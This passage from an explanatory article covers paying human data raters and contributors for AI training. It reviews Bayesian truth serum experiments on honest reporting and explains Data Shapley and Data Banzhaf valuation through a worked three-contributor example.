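Nobody received money in the sushi test, so it can't show how people respond to the rule. Weaver and Prelec tested the truth serum with paid participants. They asked 133 people which of 72 names and terms they recognized, 24 of which were made up. In the serum groups, the third of participants with the highest scores earned $25 each, while in the control groups the $25 went to a random third. Some participants in both conditions also got 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognize, which gave them a reason to exaggerate.

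People in the serum groups claimed to recognize fewer of the invented items and about as many of the real ones. This held even when they could earn money by exaggerating. They also spent about 14% longer on the questions, which suggests they took more care.

The instructions could explain part of the effect, because participants read that an MIT professor had invented a method that rewards honesty and published it in *Science*. In a later experiment, Weaver and Prelec paid people by their scores without any explanation. These participants claimed to recognize fewer invented items as the survey went on, so they seem to have learned from the payments themselves. The serum also worked better than asking people to sign an oath to be honest.

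A larger online experiment is harder to interpret. In *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017) asked 3,854 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to toss a coin five times and report the results. Everyone earned a cent for each head they reported. Honest reports would be expected to show 50% tails, but tails made up 43% of the reported tosses without the serum and 47% with it.

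Participants in the serum group didn't see their scores. They knew only that an algorithm would assess their honesty and that the top third would get 50 cents, ten times what anyone could gain by lying about all five tosses. The warning alone could have produced the improvement. In a second experiment, with dice, Frank and colleagues showed one group the score for each option, but it was not significantly more honest than a group given only the warning. Whether the scoring or the warning improves honesty may not matter to a company at first, but a warning could lose its effect on raters who work for months and learn what they can get away with.

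These experiments measure how honestly people report what they already know. A rater comparing two long answers has to put in effort to reach a judgment before reporting it, and more pay won't help if they lack the knowledge to judge. The results are therefore encouraging about reducing simple carelessness, but they are weak evidence about difficult labels.

Little of this theory seems to have reached the AI industry. Liu, Cai and colleagues describe current practice as a mixture of trust and laborious checks by experts. They quote an anonymous post by a rater on the platform Outlier, who complained that people cheat, lose their accounts and then protest that they weren't paid. One post can't show how common this is. But dismissal without pay is a bonus contract with a very large penalty, and even careful raters sometimes fail a short test. A rater who passes 90% of checks and is tested on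 ten labels every week has a 58% chance of getting fewer than eight right at least once in 12 weeks. Longer tests would make such accidents rarer, and a small deduction for each failed check would make them less costly.

### Paying contributors for their effect on a model

Companies also buy finished data from publishers, specialists and other contributors. A company can estimate the value of each contributor's data by training models with and without it and comparing their performance, although this would not work for one rater among many. But the value of a dataset depends on what other data the company has, so a second copy of the same textbook adds little.

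Data Shapley deals with this by applying a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation. It averages what a contributor adds over every order in which the contributors could have joined:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ contributors, $S$ is a group that doesn't include contributor $i$, and $v(S)$ is the measured performance of a model trained on that group's data.

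Suppose a model scores 50% on a test without any of the data from contributors A, B and C. It scores 70% with A's data alone, 53% with B's and 52% with C's. It scores 71% with A and B, 71% with A and C, 54% with B and C, and 72% with all three. The table shows how many percentage points each contributor adds:

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 20 | 1 | 1 |
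| A, C, B | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| B, A, C | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| B, C, A | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| C, A, B | 19 | 1 | 2 |
| C, B, A | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 18.8 | 1.8 | 1.3 |

The values add up to 22 points, which is what the three contributors achieve together. If the company pays $100 per point, A gets $1,883, B gets $183 and C gets $133.

Measured performance is noisy, however. Two training runs on the same data can give different results, and a test with 2,000 questions has a standard error of about one percentage point. If each of the eight scores has an independent error of that size, each Shapley value has a standard error of 0.75 points, which is 4% of A's value but 56% of C's. C's measured value exceeds B's 31% of the time. A's payment is therefore fairly reliable, while the difference between the payments to B and C is largely due to chance. With dozens of contributors, most might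 be in the same position as B and C.

Data Banzhaf uses another way of dividing credit, which John Banzhaf proposed in the 1960s to measure voting power. It gives equal weight to every group that the contributor could join:

$$\psi_i = \frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}}\sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

In the example, the values are 18.75 for A, 1.75 for B and 1.25 for C. With only three contributors, this rule confuses B and C just as often as Shapley's does, but it has an advantage when there are more. With ten, a company can compare performance with and without a given contributor for 512 groups of the others. Shapley's formula puts a tenth of the total weight on the single comparison in which the contributor joins nobody, and another tenth on the one in which they join all nine others. A tenth of any error in either comparison therefore goes into the payment.

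Banzhaf's formula values a contributor by averaging the comparisons, each with a weight of 1/512. Equal weights minimize the variance of that average when the comparisons are equally noisy and their errors are independent. If each test score has a standard error of one point, a contributor's value has a standard error of 0.06 points under Banzhaf's formula and 0.22 points under Shapley's.

Greater stability doesn't guarantee a better ranking. Banzhaf's rule gives less weight to how much data helps a model that has little other data. If two contributors' data differ mainly in that respect, the gap between their values may shrink as much as the noise. The values also don't add up to the total gain (21.75 points instead of 22 in the example), so a company with a fixed budget has to rescale them.

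With ten contributors, both rules require 1,024 training runs, so in practice companies would have to estimate the values from a random sample of groups. This is easier for Banzhaf's rule. The company can toss a coin to decide whether each contributor is in a group, train a model on the group's data, and repeat. A contributor's estimated value is the average score of the groups that include them minus the average score of the groups that don't, so every run helps to estimate everyone's value.

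Contributors can also manipulate their share. If two contributors supply the same data, worth 20 points, Shapley's rule gives each of them 10. If one of them registers a second account and submits the data again, each account gets 6.7 points, so the person with two accounts gets 13.3 without adding anything new. Banzhaf's rule gives each of the three accounts 5 points, so that person still gets 10, but the total rises to 13.3 once the company rescales the values to match its budget. Removing duplicates before calculating the values would stop exact copies but not paraphrases.

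The test determines which data count as valuable. Data in a rare dialect will earn almost nothing if only five of 2,000 test questions use that dialect, however useful the data are to the people who speak it. The company could measure performance on the dialect separately and set aside part of the budget for it, but would need enough test questions in the dialect to tell a real improvement from noise.
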